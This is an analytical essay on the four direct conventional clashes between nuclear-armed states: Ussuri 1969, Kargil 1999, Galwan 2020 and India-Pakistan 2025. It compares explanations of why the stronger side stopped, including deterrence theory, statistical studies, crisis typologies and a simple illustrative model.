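# Direct fights between nuclear-armed states and how far the stronger side could press

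## The four fights and the terms needed to compare them

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and pairs of them have fought each other directly only a few times. Those fights are the main evidence on how much a state can take or destroy if it can win every conventional battle against a nuclear-armed rival.

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, thought a stronger state could hardly press a nuclear-armed rival at all. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes him as writing that nuclear weapons "negate the advantages of conventional superiority", because a state that escalates risks a nuclear strike. Conventional superiority is an advantage in non-nuclear military power, either overall or at the place of the fighting. Yet stronger states have shelled and bombed nuclear-armed rivals, and have then stopped well short of what their forces could do.

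### The fights

The Soviet Union and China fought in March 1969 over Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, which forms part of their border. After a Soviet build-up along the border and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, Mao Zedong wanted to show that China would resist. On 2 March about 300 Chinese soldiers hiding on the island ambushed a Soviet patrol. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) puts the Soviet dead at 31. The Soviet Union, far stronger in tanks, artillery, aircraft and nuclear weapons, apparently started a second, larger battle there on 15 March, and then threatened China for months. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) treats the reopening of border talks that October as the end of the nuclear crisis.

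India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore to mend relations. That same year, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control (LoC), which separates Indian-administered from Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil. India, with the larger army and air force, retook most of the heights between May and July, and Pakistan pulled back under American pressure. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Sood (2026) sees these events as showing the limits of the idea that nuclear weapons freeze territorial disputes.

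In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley in eastern Ladakh. The valley lies along the Line of Actual Control (LAC), the undemarcated line between Indian-held and Chinese-held territory, and each government accused the other's troops of crossing first. China was stronger overall in both conventional and nuclear forces. More than twenty soldiers died in that year's skirmishes, mostly from blows, falls and cold. The two armies separated at the site within weeks, but the wider standoff continued.

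The most recent fight began after terrorists killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) credits India with precise standoff strikes across large parts of Pakistan. A standoff strike is an attack with missiles, drones or glide bombs launched from outside the other side's airspace or defences. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft on the first day but did little visible damage to Indian forces afterwards. A ceasefire reached with heavy American involvement ended the fighting on 10 May.

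"Stronger" describes some of these pairs only roughly. In 1969 China had about 59 divisions near the border and the Soviet Union had 27 to 34, according to the American intelligence estimates that Gerson uses, but the Chinese divisions were lightly armed and moved on foot. The gap was narrower still in 2025. Clary describes the two militaries as close to parity, and Sood writes that Pakistan is convinced, "rightly or wrongly", that its conventional forces are inferior. India had larger forces and could strike deeper, but it did not win every engagement.

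The weaker side started the fighting in 1969 and 1999. Who started it at Galwan is in dispute, and in 2025 India fired first, in response to an attack it blamed on Pakistan. So the stronger state did not set out to conquer or disarm the other in any of the four fights. This makes them good evidence of how hard a stronger state hits back when provoked, but weaker evidence of how far it could press if it planned to from the beginning.

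### Which fights count

Other lists are shorter or longer. In 2010, Gerson counted two direct conventional conflicts between nuclear-armed states, the Ussuri clashes and Kargil. Clary, in a Stimson Center paper, adds May 2025 as the third case of "serious, deadly hostilities" and leaves out Galwan because nobody used a firearm. Max Margulies and Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute at West Point, writing just after the 2025 ceasefire, also include the India–China skirmishes and the India–Pakistan clash of 2019.

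Clary's rule makes sense for counting wars. It works badly for a question about restraint, since it would throw out the fight in which both armies held back the most. Galwan is also the only one of the four in which China was the stronger side, and the only one between two states that had each declared a policy of no first use, meaning that they would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. (India's version also allows a nuclear reply to chemical or biological attack.)

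The list excludes two borderline cases. The first is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots fought American aircraft, as SOFREP's *One of the closest brushes with nuclear war was Russia vs China* recounts. Both countries had nuclear weapons by then, but the Soviet pilots flew covertly, and China, which fought openly on the ground, did not test a nuclear device until 1964. The second is India's 2019 air strike at Balakot in Pakistan. It was much smaller than the 2025 strikes and makes more sense as a step toward them than as a separate test of how far India would go.

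### The nuclear forces on each side

Waltz's argument depends on the weaker side having a usable arsenal, so each side's stockpile at the time matters. For 1969, the usual figures come from Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, two analysts who spent decades estimating stockpiles. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reprints their yearly table. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Fact Sheet* gives a projection for 1999. For 2020, Axios' *How the world's nuclear stockpiles have shifted since Hiroshima* (2020), which relies on Kristensen and Matt Korda, and Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* give different estimates. For 2025, Sood gives a range from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

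| Fight | Conventionally stronger side | Weaker side | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ussuri, 1969 | Soviet Union: about 10,500 warheads | China: about 50 | CNDP | Number of Soviet short-range weapons |
| Kargil, 1999 | India: material for about 82 weapons | Pakistan: material for about 30 | Institute for Science and International Security | Potential weapons, projected to the end of 1999; actual warheads unknown |
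| Galwan, 2020 | China: 290–350 warheads | India: 130–150 | Axios; Atomic Archive | Estimates for the same year differ by up to a fifth |
| May 2025 | India: 160–180 warheads | Pakistan: 160–180 | Sood | One range for both countries; neither publishes a figure |

The 1969 row is more reliable than it looks. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) warns of great uncertainty about Soviet non-strategic weapons, but no plausible error there would close a gap of 200 to 1. Norris and Kristensen halved their figure for China in 2006 after new information emerged, but this probably doesn't undermine the 1969 figure of 50, because the two series diverge only after 1975, when Atomic Archive has 180 Chinese warheads and the older table has 185.

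The 1999 row is the least reliable. Its figures work out to one weapon for every 5 kilograms of plutonium for India and about every 20 kilograms of enriched uranium for Pakistan, so they show what each country could have built from its stock, not what it had assembled. David Albright, the institute's president, later estimated that India had 60 weapons in late 1998, compared with the 78 projected for that year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *SANDNet Weekly Update, March 8, 2000* (2000). By October 2000 he thought that Pakistan held more weapons material than India and had probably turned more of it into weapons, as the Nautilus Institute's *SANDNet Weekly Update, October 25, 2000* (2000) reported. The weaker side at Kargil may therefore have had the larger arsenal.

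Only the Soviet Union had an overwhelming nuclear lead as well as a conventional one. China's nuclear lead over India in 2020 was about two to one, and in 2025 neither India nor Pakistan had a clear nuclear lead.

### Deterrence and the room beneath it

Deterrence is the use of threats to keep somebody from acting. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces the attacker that retaliation will do too much damage. Air defences deter by denial. Nuclear weapons deter mostly by punishment, which requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Albert Wohlstetter argued for this requirement in 1958 in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, warning that deterrence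 "is not automatic".

A warhead count is a poor guide to that ability. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 warheads, and that the attempts are independent. The attacker would destroy all 50 less than 8 times in 100, and on average two or three would survive. That is a terrible gamble, which is why a small arsenal can deter a huge one. But this calculation assumes that the warheads are scattered. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, believed that China, India and Pakistan all kept theirs in central storage, where one hit might destroy many. Gerson finds that China's leaders in 1969 did not trust their arsenal to deter a Soviet strike, and relied instead on the threat that the Soviets would face a long conventional war against China's vast population.

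A state's nuclear threshold is the level of harm or danger at which it would use nuclear weapons. China and India officially set theirs at a nuclear attack, though India also includes chemical and biological attacks. Pakistan has adopted full spectrum deterrence, a policy of using nuclear weapons to deter threats at every level, including conventional ones, and it deliberately keeps its exact threshold vague. Sood argues that this vagueness strengthens the deterrent because Indian planners cannot know which step would cross the threshold. States can also exploit that doubt through nuclear signalling, which is the use of words or military moves to remind others that nuclear weapons might be used.

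The best-known theory of fighting below the threshold is the stability–instability paradox, which holds that when nuclear weapons make all-out war unlikely, smaller fights become more likely. Gerson credits the phrase to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror" described a nuclear balance added to the older balance of armies, each working by its own logic. If neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and both know it, then neither will start a nuclear war over something small, and both may feel freer to start a conventional one. But Snyder also saw that a conventional war might escalate step by step to a nuclear one, and that fear of this could deter the conventional war too.

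Robert Jervis, who did much to spread the idea in the 1980s, gave more weight to this second thought. Because nobody can guarantee that a limited war will stay limited, leaders ought to be wary of any fight when both sides have survivable arsenals. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), as Sood summarises it, Jervis held that war between nuclear powers had become "unthinkable". Margulies and Sullivan of the Modern War Institute, by contrast, argue that a nuclear threat is credible only over vital interests, so states can safely fight over lesser ones if each knows where the other draws the line. That condition is hard to meet with Pakistan, which keeps its nuclear threshold deliberately vague.

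The paradox fits some of the fights better than others. Sood thinks Pakistan's generals saw their new weapons as a tool for keeping India off balance, which is close to what the theory predicts for Kargil. Gerson finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on China's decision to attack in 1969 and made Mao neither bolder nor more careful. The theory mainly explains why a small fight starts. It does not measure how large the fight can grow before it stops being small, which is what a state with conventional superiority needs to know.

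### Stopping point and ceiling

The stopping point and the ceiling are easy to confuse. The stopping point is the most force the stronger side actually used in a fight, which historians can establish, at least roughly, from craters, casualty lists and the weapons each side fired. The ceiling, which nobody can observe, is the most force the stronger side could use before the risk of nuclear retaliation made it not worth going further.

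Suppose the next step up, such as moving from bombing militant camps to bombing air bases, would bring the stronger side a gain *G*, net of ordinary losses in lives, money and goodwill abroad. Suppose it would also add *p* to the chance of a nuclear reply, which would inflict a loss *L*. The step is worth taking only while *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, and the ceiling is the last step that meets this condition. The ceiling is therefore a limit the stronger side sets for itself, distinct from the nuclear threshold, which the weaker side sets. A cautious state that cannot locate its rival's threshold will have a ceiling some way below it. A state that could destroy or intercept most of its rival's warheads would face a smaller *L* and so have a higher ceiling.

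Now suppose that *G* is zero or less because the air bases are not worth losing the pilots. The state would stop even if *p* were zero, but an outside observer would see the same restraint in either case. If leaders judge the risk correctly, the stopping point shows that the ceiling was at least that high, but not how much higher it could have been. Even this lower limit is uncertain, because leaders who misjudge *p* can go past their ceiling without disaster.

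Telling the two kinds of restraint apart requires evidence of the reasons behind them, such as orders, war plans and what leaders told each other in private. That evidence is patchy for these fights. Gerson had new memoirs and documents, but found the central archives in China and Russia still hard to access. Clary wrote within weeks of the 2025 ceasefire and reported extraordinary problems with the data. At the time, the Indian government would not say whether it had lost aircraft.

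## Three explanations of why the stronger side stopped

People who agree on what happened in these fights still disagree about why the stronger side stopped. Some hold that nuclear risk set the limit. Others mainly credit limited aims, terrain, military capacity, diplomacy and agreements. A third group, which includes Indian officials, accepts that nuclear weapons limit a war but thinks a determined state can raise that limit. A single fight can be consistent with more than one of these views, but they lead to very different conclusions about how hard a stronger state could press next time.

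### Nuclear risk set the limit

Jervis's fear that a limited war might not stay limited covers unplanned as well as deliberate escalation. A commander under attack may act on his own, a warning system may give a false alarm, or a leader may mistake a raid for the start of an invasion. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, called the deliberate use of this danger a "threat that leaves something to chance". It helps the weaker side because a threat to let a dangerous fight go on is much easier to believe than a threat to launch a nuclear strike, which would be suicidal against a state that can strike back.

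Jervis doubted that better crisis management would help much. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, quotes his comparison with Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other. Better brakes would only make the drivers go faster, because they need the danger to frighten each other. Waltz concluded more bluntly that "fighting beyond the trip wire level serves no useful purpose" (quoted in *Threading the Needle*, 2025). A tripwire is a small force whose loss commits its owner to a violent response.

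This theory of a "nuclear revolution" has many critics. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews several of their books, which predict a much grimmer future of rivalry between nuclear-armed states. Yet it finds that these books support Jervis on one point, that the danger of unintended escalation acts as a brake on war when both sides are vulnerable.

Pakistani strategists rely more on the threat of deliberate nuclear use than on the risk of accident. Sood describes their weapons as an "equaliser" against India's conventional superiority. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's arsenal, has listed the conditions under which Pakistan would use it. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald 2019) quotes them: India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large part of its armed forces, strangles its economy or causes large-scale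 internal subversion. Pervez Musharraf, a former president, described a much lower threshold. He recalled asking foreign leaders to warn India that if its troops took "even a step" across the line, the war would not stay conventional.

Under Kidwai's list, India could bomb a good deal before facing a nuclear response, while Musharraf's message would rule out even a small raid on foot. Because Pakistan is deliberately vague, its published red lines are poor evidence of where the real threshold lies.

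Arif, an analyst in Islamabad, applies the argument to May 2025 in *Escalation and Restraint*. She writes that Pakistan's arsenal affected what India felt free to do, "placing an operational cap on crisis escalation", and warns that treating the arsenal as a bluff invites miscalculation. But she offers no evidence from Indian decision-making, and infers the cap from the restraint it is supposed to explain.

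Kidwai and Jervis also describe different kinds of limit. Johnson distinguishes a "red-line model", in which small fights carry a negligible risk of nuclear war, from a "brinkmanship model", in which they always carry some. If the stronger side faces a red line and knows where it is, it can safely use almost any amount of force short of it. If the risk rises gradually instead, every extra step makes nuclear war more likely, even if none follows.

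### Other limits did most of the work

Arzan Tarapore, a scholar of Indian military strategy, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* that Kargil is not a case of nuclear deterrence, though people often cite it as proof that the bomb restrained India. On this view, a state that only wants its own hilltops back has no reason to seize a city, and a state whose army can't get through the mountains will stop there. Bell and Miller (2013) make a similar point about nuclear-armed states in general. Conventional war between great powers is very destructive, and most nuclear-armed states are far apart, so many of these pairs would have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons.

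Military capacity can matter even when the nuclear balance stays the same. *Threading the Needle* compares Kargil with Operation Parakram, India's mobilisation against Pakistan after gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001. The conventional balance, the nuclear balance and both sides' nuclear postures changed little between the two crises, but India got Pakistan to withdraw in the first and failed to get its main demands in the second. The article attributes the difference to India having a limited operation that worked in 1999 and lacking one in 2001–02. Nuclear risk still matters in this account because it is why the operation had to be limited.

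The evidence on diplomacy is harder to interpret. Paul Kapur, who studies South Asian security, quotes V. P. Malik, India's army chief during Kargil, as saying that India stayed on its side of the line because its leaders "felt that India needed to make its case and get international support". Sumit Ganguly, another specialist, finds this implausible because the Indian public was angry, an election was coming, and the government had few qualms about using force. He concludes that Pakistan's bomb must have been the main reason, though he admits that no clear public statement proves it. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) compare the two accounts in *No paradox here* and judge that the available evidence isn't enough to choose between them. Malik's testimony is at least direct evidence about motives, whereas Ganguly's argument by elimination works only if he has considered every other motive.

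Low stakes may be enough to explain the restraint between India and China. Sood thinks China is unlikely to make nuclear threats over a remote area that matters less to it than Taiwan. He sees no temptation for either side to use nuclear coercion as long as the fighting stays in eastern Ladakh.

But some of these other limits are partly nuclear themselves. Arif points out that foreign governments rush to intervene between India and Pakistan because they fear a nuclear war. If India stops because Washington pressures it, and Washington does so because it fears nuclear war, the limit is diplomatic but would be weaker or absent if Pakistan had no nuclear weapons.

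### The limit can be moved

After the fighting in May 2025, General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said that he had found both sides rational in thought and action, and asked "why should we assume that in the nuclear domain, there will be irrationality", as quoted by the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar in The Wire. This implies that a rational Pakistan would not start a nuclear war over damage it could survive, which leaves India free to inflict quite a lot. Indian politicians have gone further and, according to Arif, dismissed Pakistan's threats as "Nuclear Bluff" and "Nuclear Blackmail". Sood is more careful. He thinks India raised the intensity and scope of its responses in 2016, 2019 and 2025 to show its growing ability and resolve, but he still expects nuclear weapons to keep both countries out of an all-out war over territory.

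Chauhan's argument is about deliberate use of nuclear weapons, so it doesn't address Schelling's point that two rational governments can stumble into a war neither wants.

Akhtar, who teaches at the University of Lahore, largely agrees with the Indian side about how much room there is for conventional fighting below the nuclear threshold. She calls nuclear weapons "boundary-setters" and sees growing scope for intense conventional punishment by both states, because drones, cruise missiles and cyber operations have given them more options between border shelling and nuclear use. Her agreement deserves some weight, since Pakistan has an interest in making that room look small. But on her account the nuclear threshold was always high, and the two states are now using more of the room below it. That would mean the fighting can go further before it stops, even though the threshold hasn't moved.

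*Threading the Needle* has the most systematic account of how a state might press a nuclear-armed rival and win. The attacker needs a limited operation that achieves something real. It also needs a strong second-strike capability, so that the other side can't escape defeat by threatening to escalate. The operation can be limited in four ways:

- in geography, for instance by staying on one side of a border;
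- in targets, by leaving alone the missile or submarine bases that the rival needs in order to retaliate;
- in the number and types of forces;
- in time, because a long fight gives more chances for mistakes and anger.

The limits reduce accidents and reassure the rival that its government and territory are safe. They also restrict what the attacker can do, so success should be rare, according to the article. It lists thirteen demands that nuclear-armed states backed with threats of limited conventional success, from the Berlin crisis of 1958–59 to the war in Ukraine. Five worked, and in all five the attacker met both conditions. The fit is impressive but probably makes the theory look stronger than it is, since the same person devised it and judged whether each state had a workable operation. That judgement is hard to make without being influenced by how the crisis ended.

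The weaker side can also move the limit by sending nuclear weapons to field units early in a crisis and letting lower-level commanders decide when to fire them. The attacker then has to avoid many more targets, and the chance of an unauthorised launch goes up.

### What the statistics show

Researchers have tried to settle part of this by counting wars. They usually compare pairs of states, year by year, according to whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons.

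Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, studied all pairs of states. He found that when both sides have nuclear weapons, the odds of war "precipitously drop", but states take more risks in smaller disputes. When only one side has them, both disputes and wars become more likely. These results support both the nuclear-risk view and the stability–instability paradox.

Earlier findings about nuclear-armed pairs of states did not hold up well. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that earlier work estimated such pairs to be about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Estimates that large tend to appear when a group has almost no wars in it, because the regression then has little data to limit the size of the effect. Bell and Miller reran Rauchhaus's data and code and traced the exaggeration to a computational error.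 With methods they considered more suitable, nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear pairs. They were also no more likely to have small fights, once the analysis accounted for how much each pair had fought before getting the bomb.

"Not significantly less likely" is a weak finding when there are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states. Bell and Miller also allow that nuclear weapons may deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. That exception matters a lot here, because a stronger state might try conquest if it didn't have to worry about nuclear weapons.

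Bailo and Goldsmith think both studies made the wrong comparison. A dataset of all pairs of states gives Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. Their own data cover 167 countries from 1954 to 2010 and contain 566,221 pair-years (one pair of states in one year). Only 1,115 of these, from 44 pairs, involve two nuclear-armed states, and 25 of the 44 pairs had no conflict. On a scale from 0 to 6 that combines hostility and deaths, nuclear-armed pairs averaged 0.25 and India–Pakistan averaged 3.54. India and Pakistan account for about 2 per cent of the nuclear pair-years but roughly a quarter of the conflict in them, so a general finding about nuclear-armed pairs can easily depend on these two countries.

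To get a fairer comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control. For each pair they built an artificial twin, a weighted mix of other pairs with a similar record of conflict in the years before both sides had nuclear weapons. They drew each twin from a pool of 17 to 27 pairs and used 21 predictors, including distance, trade and military strength. They then checked whether the real pair fought more than its twin after both sides had nuclear weapons.

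The stability–instability paradox held for India and Pakistan after 1990, but not for China and India after 1988 or the United States and North Korea after 2006. The researchers expected nuclear weapons to embolden a weaker side that cares more about the dispute, which they think describes Pakistan. It also describes North Korea, but the effect did not appear there. The data end in 2010, before the Galwan clash and the large Indian strikes.

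Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, attribute the mixed results to the neglect of indirect conflict. When they added a measure of it, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. If this is right, studies of direct fights miss part of the instability that the paradox predicts. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, examines the paradox with a formal model in which either side may be tempted to strike first with nuclear weapons. In the model, that temptation makes conventional war much less likely.

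A separate debate is about whether nuclear threats work. In a 2017 study that combined statistics with case studies, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help with anything beyond self-defence. They called the weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*). Compellence is the use of threats to make somebody act. The weapons are poor at this because few people believe a threat to start a nuclear war for political gain. Matthew Kroenig and others argue that nuclear threats can work, especially for the side with the larger arsenal.

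If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a stronger state gets little help from its own arsenal when it presses a rival. The weaker state's nuclear threats are hard to believe unless its survival is at stake. That suggests the stronger state has plenty of room for small and medium-sized attacks but reaches a limit as the damage approaches the thresholds on Kidwai's list.

All these studies measure whether states fight or get their way, but none measures how much force the stronger side had left when it stopped, so they can't show why it stopped.

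### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

Bell and Macdonald think the studies conflict because researchers have lumped together crises that work differently. They sort crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether the leaders can control escalation.

A large gap between the arsenals can create an incentive for first use, because the stronger side may hope to destroy the weaker arsenal and the weaker side may feel that it has to use its weapons or lose them. A posture that threatens early use to make up for a weak army can also create one. These incentives affect decisions only if leaders see an advantage in first use. Control depends on firm command over the weapons, red lines that both sides understand, distance between nuclear forces and the fighting, and reliable communication.

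| Type of crisis | Incentive for first use | Leaders' control | What tends to decide the outcome | Bell and Macdonald's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability–instability | Low | High | Conventional balance | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | High | High | Conventional balance at first, nuclear balance nearer the threshold | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Low | Low | Which side will run more risk | Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 |
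| Firestorm | High | Low | Nuclear balance | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

"Control" here refers to how escalation happens, not how far it goes. Leaders in a staircase crisis could deliberately escalate, step by step, to nuclear use. A state with conventional superiority has the most room to press in the stability–instability type. In a staircase crisis, its advantage is useful at lower levels of escalation but becomes dangerous near the other side's red lines. Where leaders lack control, even a modest attack might go badly wrong.

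Bell and Macdonald put Kargil in the staircase group because Pakistan's posture threatened first use, while the small battle zone and India's caution about Pakistan's red lines kept the war manageable. They put Doklam, a standoff near the point where India, China and Bhutan meet, in the stability–instability group because India and China both had no-first-use policies and neither had nuclear weapons near the site. The same was true at Galwan three years later, so it belongs in that group too.

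The Ussuri clashes are not among the paper's examples. The Soviet lead of 200 to 1 in warheads would count as an incentive for first use if leaders on either side saw it as one. The 1969 crisis would then be a "staircase" if Moscow and Beijing had a lot of control over escalation, or a "firestorm" if they had little.

A newer study, *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), published by the British American Security Information Council, a think tank, draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. McClafferty finds that both sides saw escalation as controllable and had little incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and that this confidence encouraged them to take greater conventional risks. Based on these findings, the crisis was of the stability–instability type.

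Pakistan threatened first use in 1999 and still does under full spectrum deterrence, yet only one of the two crises counts as a staircase. The posture hardly changed, so perceptions must explain most of the difference. Either people on both sides came to believe that Pakistan would carry out its threat only in extreme circumstances, or they found it easier to say so after the crisis had ended safely. Interviews with people who didn't make the decisions can't rule out the second possibility.

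The coding of older cases is also open to dispute. Green and Long (2019), in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, accept that nuclear crises differ in kind but propose another way to classify them. The typology helps identify which dangers to look for, but it is less reliable for proving what restrained anyone, because the analyst has to judge the incentives before the typology can give an answer.

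### What a fight that stayed conventional can prove

All four fights stayed conventional, so each one shows that the weaker side put up with a certain amount of force on that occasion. If India bombs an air base and Pakistan does not use nuclear weapons, Pakistan's threshold for using them that day was above that level of attack, but it may have been just above it or far above it.

The qualification "on that occasion" matters because a government's threshold can change with circumstances. A government may tolerate four days of missile strikes because it expects a ceasefire, but not four weeks. It may accept a cratered runway but panic if the same missile lands near a nuclear storage site. The threshold depends on a decision that has yet to be made, and the person making it may not know in advance what they would do.

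Chance weakens the evidence further. Suppose each of the four fights had carried a horrifying one-in-five risk of nuclear war. If the risks were independent, all four would still have stayed conventional about 41 per cent of the time. By the usual 95 per cent standard, four safe outcomes rule out only an average risk of more than about 53 per cent per fight. Nobody thinks the risk was near that high, but the reasons for believing it was lower have to come from knowledge of the governments and their weapons.

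India's experience since 2016 shows only that Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons in reply to those particular attacks, which is a narrower claim than some Indian politicians have made. It doesn't show that Pakistan is bluffing about the much larger attacks on Kidwai's list, because India has not carried one out since both countries tested nuclear weapons.

### A simple model of where to stop

The simple algebraic model below shows how the three views fit together. It is only an illustration with made-up numbers, and it comes from none of the works above. It uses the old idea that more force improves a state's chances in the conventional fight but also raises the risk of nuclear war. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) builds this trade-off into a much fuller model.

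Let *x* be the level of force that the stronger side uses. Pressing to that level is worth

*bx* − *cx*²/2 − *kLx*²/2

Here *b* is the gain from each unit of force, and *c* sets how quickly the conventional and political costs grow, such as dead soldiers, lost aircraft and angry allies. The chance of nuclear war is *kx*²/2, and *L* is the loss that a nuclear war would bring. The squares make both kinds of cost rise faster than the force itself. One more unit of force brings in *b* and costs (*c* + *kL*)*x*, so the best place to stop is where the two are equal:

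*x* = *b*/(*c* + *kL*)

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, the best level is 5 when *kL* = 1. If the rival is more likely to go nuclear or could do more damage, so that *kL* = 9, the best level falls to 1, as the nuclear-risk view in its pure form predicts.

If the two costs are swapped, so that *c* = 9 and *kL* = 1, the best level is again 1. The two states look the same from outside, though the first is held back mainly by fear of nuclear war and the second mainly by difficult mountain terrain and international hostility. An observer could tell them apart only if the nuclear risk went away. The first state would then go from 1 to 10, and the second from 1 to about 1.1.

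Those who think the limit can move are claiming that *kL* has fallen, or that leaders used to overestimate it. But the stopping point also rises with the gain, *b*. If *b* doubles, perhaps because a terrorist attack has enraged voters, the best level of force doubles in both cases. Increasingly large responses are therefore poor evidence that the nuclear limit has moved.

A state can also stop because it lacks the means to go further. If its best level is 5 but its army can manage only 3, the state will stop at 3 with its ceiling still at 5. New weapons would then let it go further without any change in nuclear risk.

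The model also implies that a more dangerous rivalry can produce a safer-looking crisis, because the stronger side stops earlier. If *L* is 10,000, a state that faces *kL* = 1 presses to 5 and runs a 1-in-800 chance of nuclear war, while a state that faces *kL* = 9 stops at 1 and runs a chance of about 1 in 2,200. A quiet crisis with little talk of nuclear weapons may therefore be one in which those weapons did a lot to restrain the stronger side.

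The weakest assumption is that more force always means more nuclear risk. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that the length of a fight matters more, since each extra day brings another chance of an accident or a misread signal. In his model, a fight turns nuclear at a constant rate *n* and ends conventionally at the rate *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is one side's chance of winning. The conventional rate is lowest in an even contest, so even contests last longest. With *α* = 1 and *n* = 0.4, again made-up values, an even fight has about a 9 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, compared with about 3.5 per cent for a fight that one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

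If Schram is right, a stronger state could sometimes reduce its risk by hitting harder and finishing sooner. He offers India's behaviour in 2019 as an example. But he limits the argument to stakes that neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over. Speed doesn't offer a safe way to win a total war, since a swift and crushing defeat of Pakistan's army would shorten the war but also meet one of Kidwai's conditions for nuclear use.

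### Where the three views disagree about each fight

In the model's terms, the argument comes down to which cost was doing the work in each fight, and whether it has changed since.

In the Ussuri clashes, the Soviet Union may have stopped because it feared either China's 50 or so warheads or a long land war against a vast population. Gerson found that China's leaders were counting on the threat of a land war. If Moscow saw it the same way, *c* was the larger term, and the 1969 clashes are weak evidence of how well a small arsenal protects a weak state. The nuclear term has grown since then. Sood puts China's arsenal at about 500 warheads and rising.

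How much fear of nuclear weapons restrained India at Kargil depends on whether India would have crossed the Line of Control if its attacks up the mountains had kept failing. If so, its restraint depended on success, and fear of nuclear weapons was at most a secondary reason. If India would have accepted defeat instead, that fear was a very strong restraint. India has since struck across the line and deep into Pakistan, so at least one of the factors that restrained it has changed.

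At Galwan, there may have been little to gain. Two states that want little from a fight will stop early whatever weapons they have, so the risk of nuclear war could have been almost irrelevant. It would matter more if either government came to see the border as vital.

May 2025 is the hardest case to explain because any of the terms could have mattered. India may have stopped because it feared Pakistan's next move, because it had lost aircraft, because Washington intervened or because it had already achieved its aims. There are also several possible reasons why India's responses have grown since 2016. Public anger would raise *b*, and standoff weapons, which keep pilots out of danger, would lower *c*. Only a fall in *kL* would mean that the nuclear limit itself had moved, though a government that wrongly believes *kL* has fallen will press just as far as one that is right.

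## Soviet pressure on China after the Ussuri clashes of 1969

The 1969 crisis tests whether a tiny nuclear arsenal can restrain a far stronger neighbour. It also tests what a much stronger state can gain from nuclear threats, because the Soviet Union spent months making them against China.

### The forces on each side

In 1965 the Soviet Union had 14 divisions near the Chinese border, and only two were ready for combat. By 1969 it had roughly twice as many divisions there, with 270,000 to 290,000 men, and about half the divisions were ready, according to the American estimates that Gerson uses. A defence treaty with Mongolia in January 1966 let it station troops there too. In 1967 it began sending SS-12 (Scaleboard) missiles to the border. These road-mobile missiles could carry a 500-kiloton warhead about 500 miles. The declassified CIA study *The Evolution of Soviet Policy in the Sino-Soviet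 Border Dispute* (1970) notes that no Soviet combat troops had previously received them. Their purpose was to support a large punitive strike on northern China, if one became unavoidable.

The Soviet Union was less clearly the stronger side on the border itself. Lyle Goldstein, in *Return to Zhenbao Island* (2001), cites figures of only 22 Soviet divisions there in 1968–69, against 47 Chinese ones. Chinese infantry divisions had 2,000 to 4,000 more men each, and shorter supply lines. Soviet forces depended on the Trans-Siberian Railway, which runs close to the border and would have been very hard to defend. Two former Soviet military intelligence officers told Goldstein that their side was too weak on the ground until the build-up of the 1970s. Yang Kuisong, a Chinese historian of the Cold War, told him that Mao thought China had the advantage.

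This is consistent with Gerson's point that better Soviet weapons made up for China's numbers. Soviet firepower could win a battle for an island, but holding a piece of Manchuria against an army the size of China's would have taken infantry that the Soviet Union did not have nearby. The Soviet Union had conventional superiority overall, but probably not for a long ground war in the Far East.

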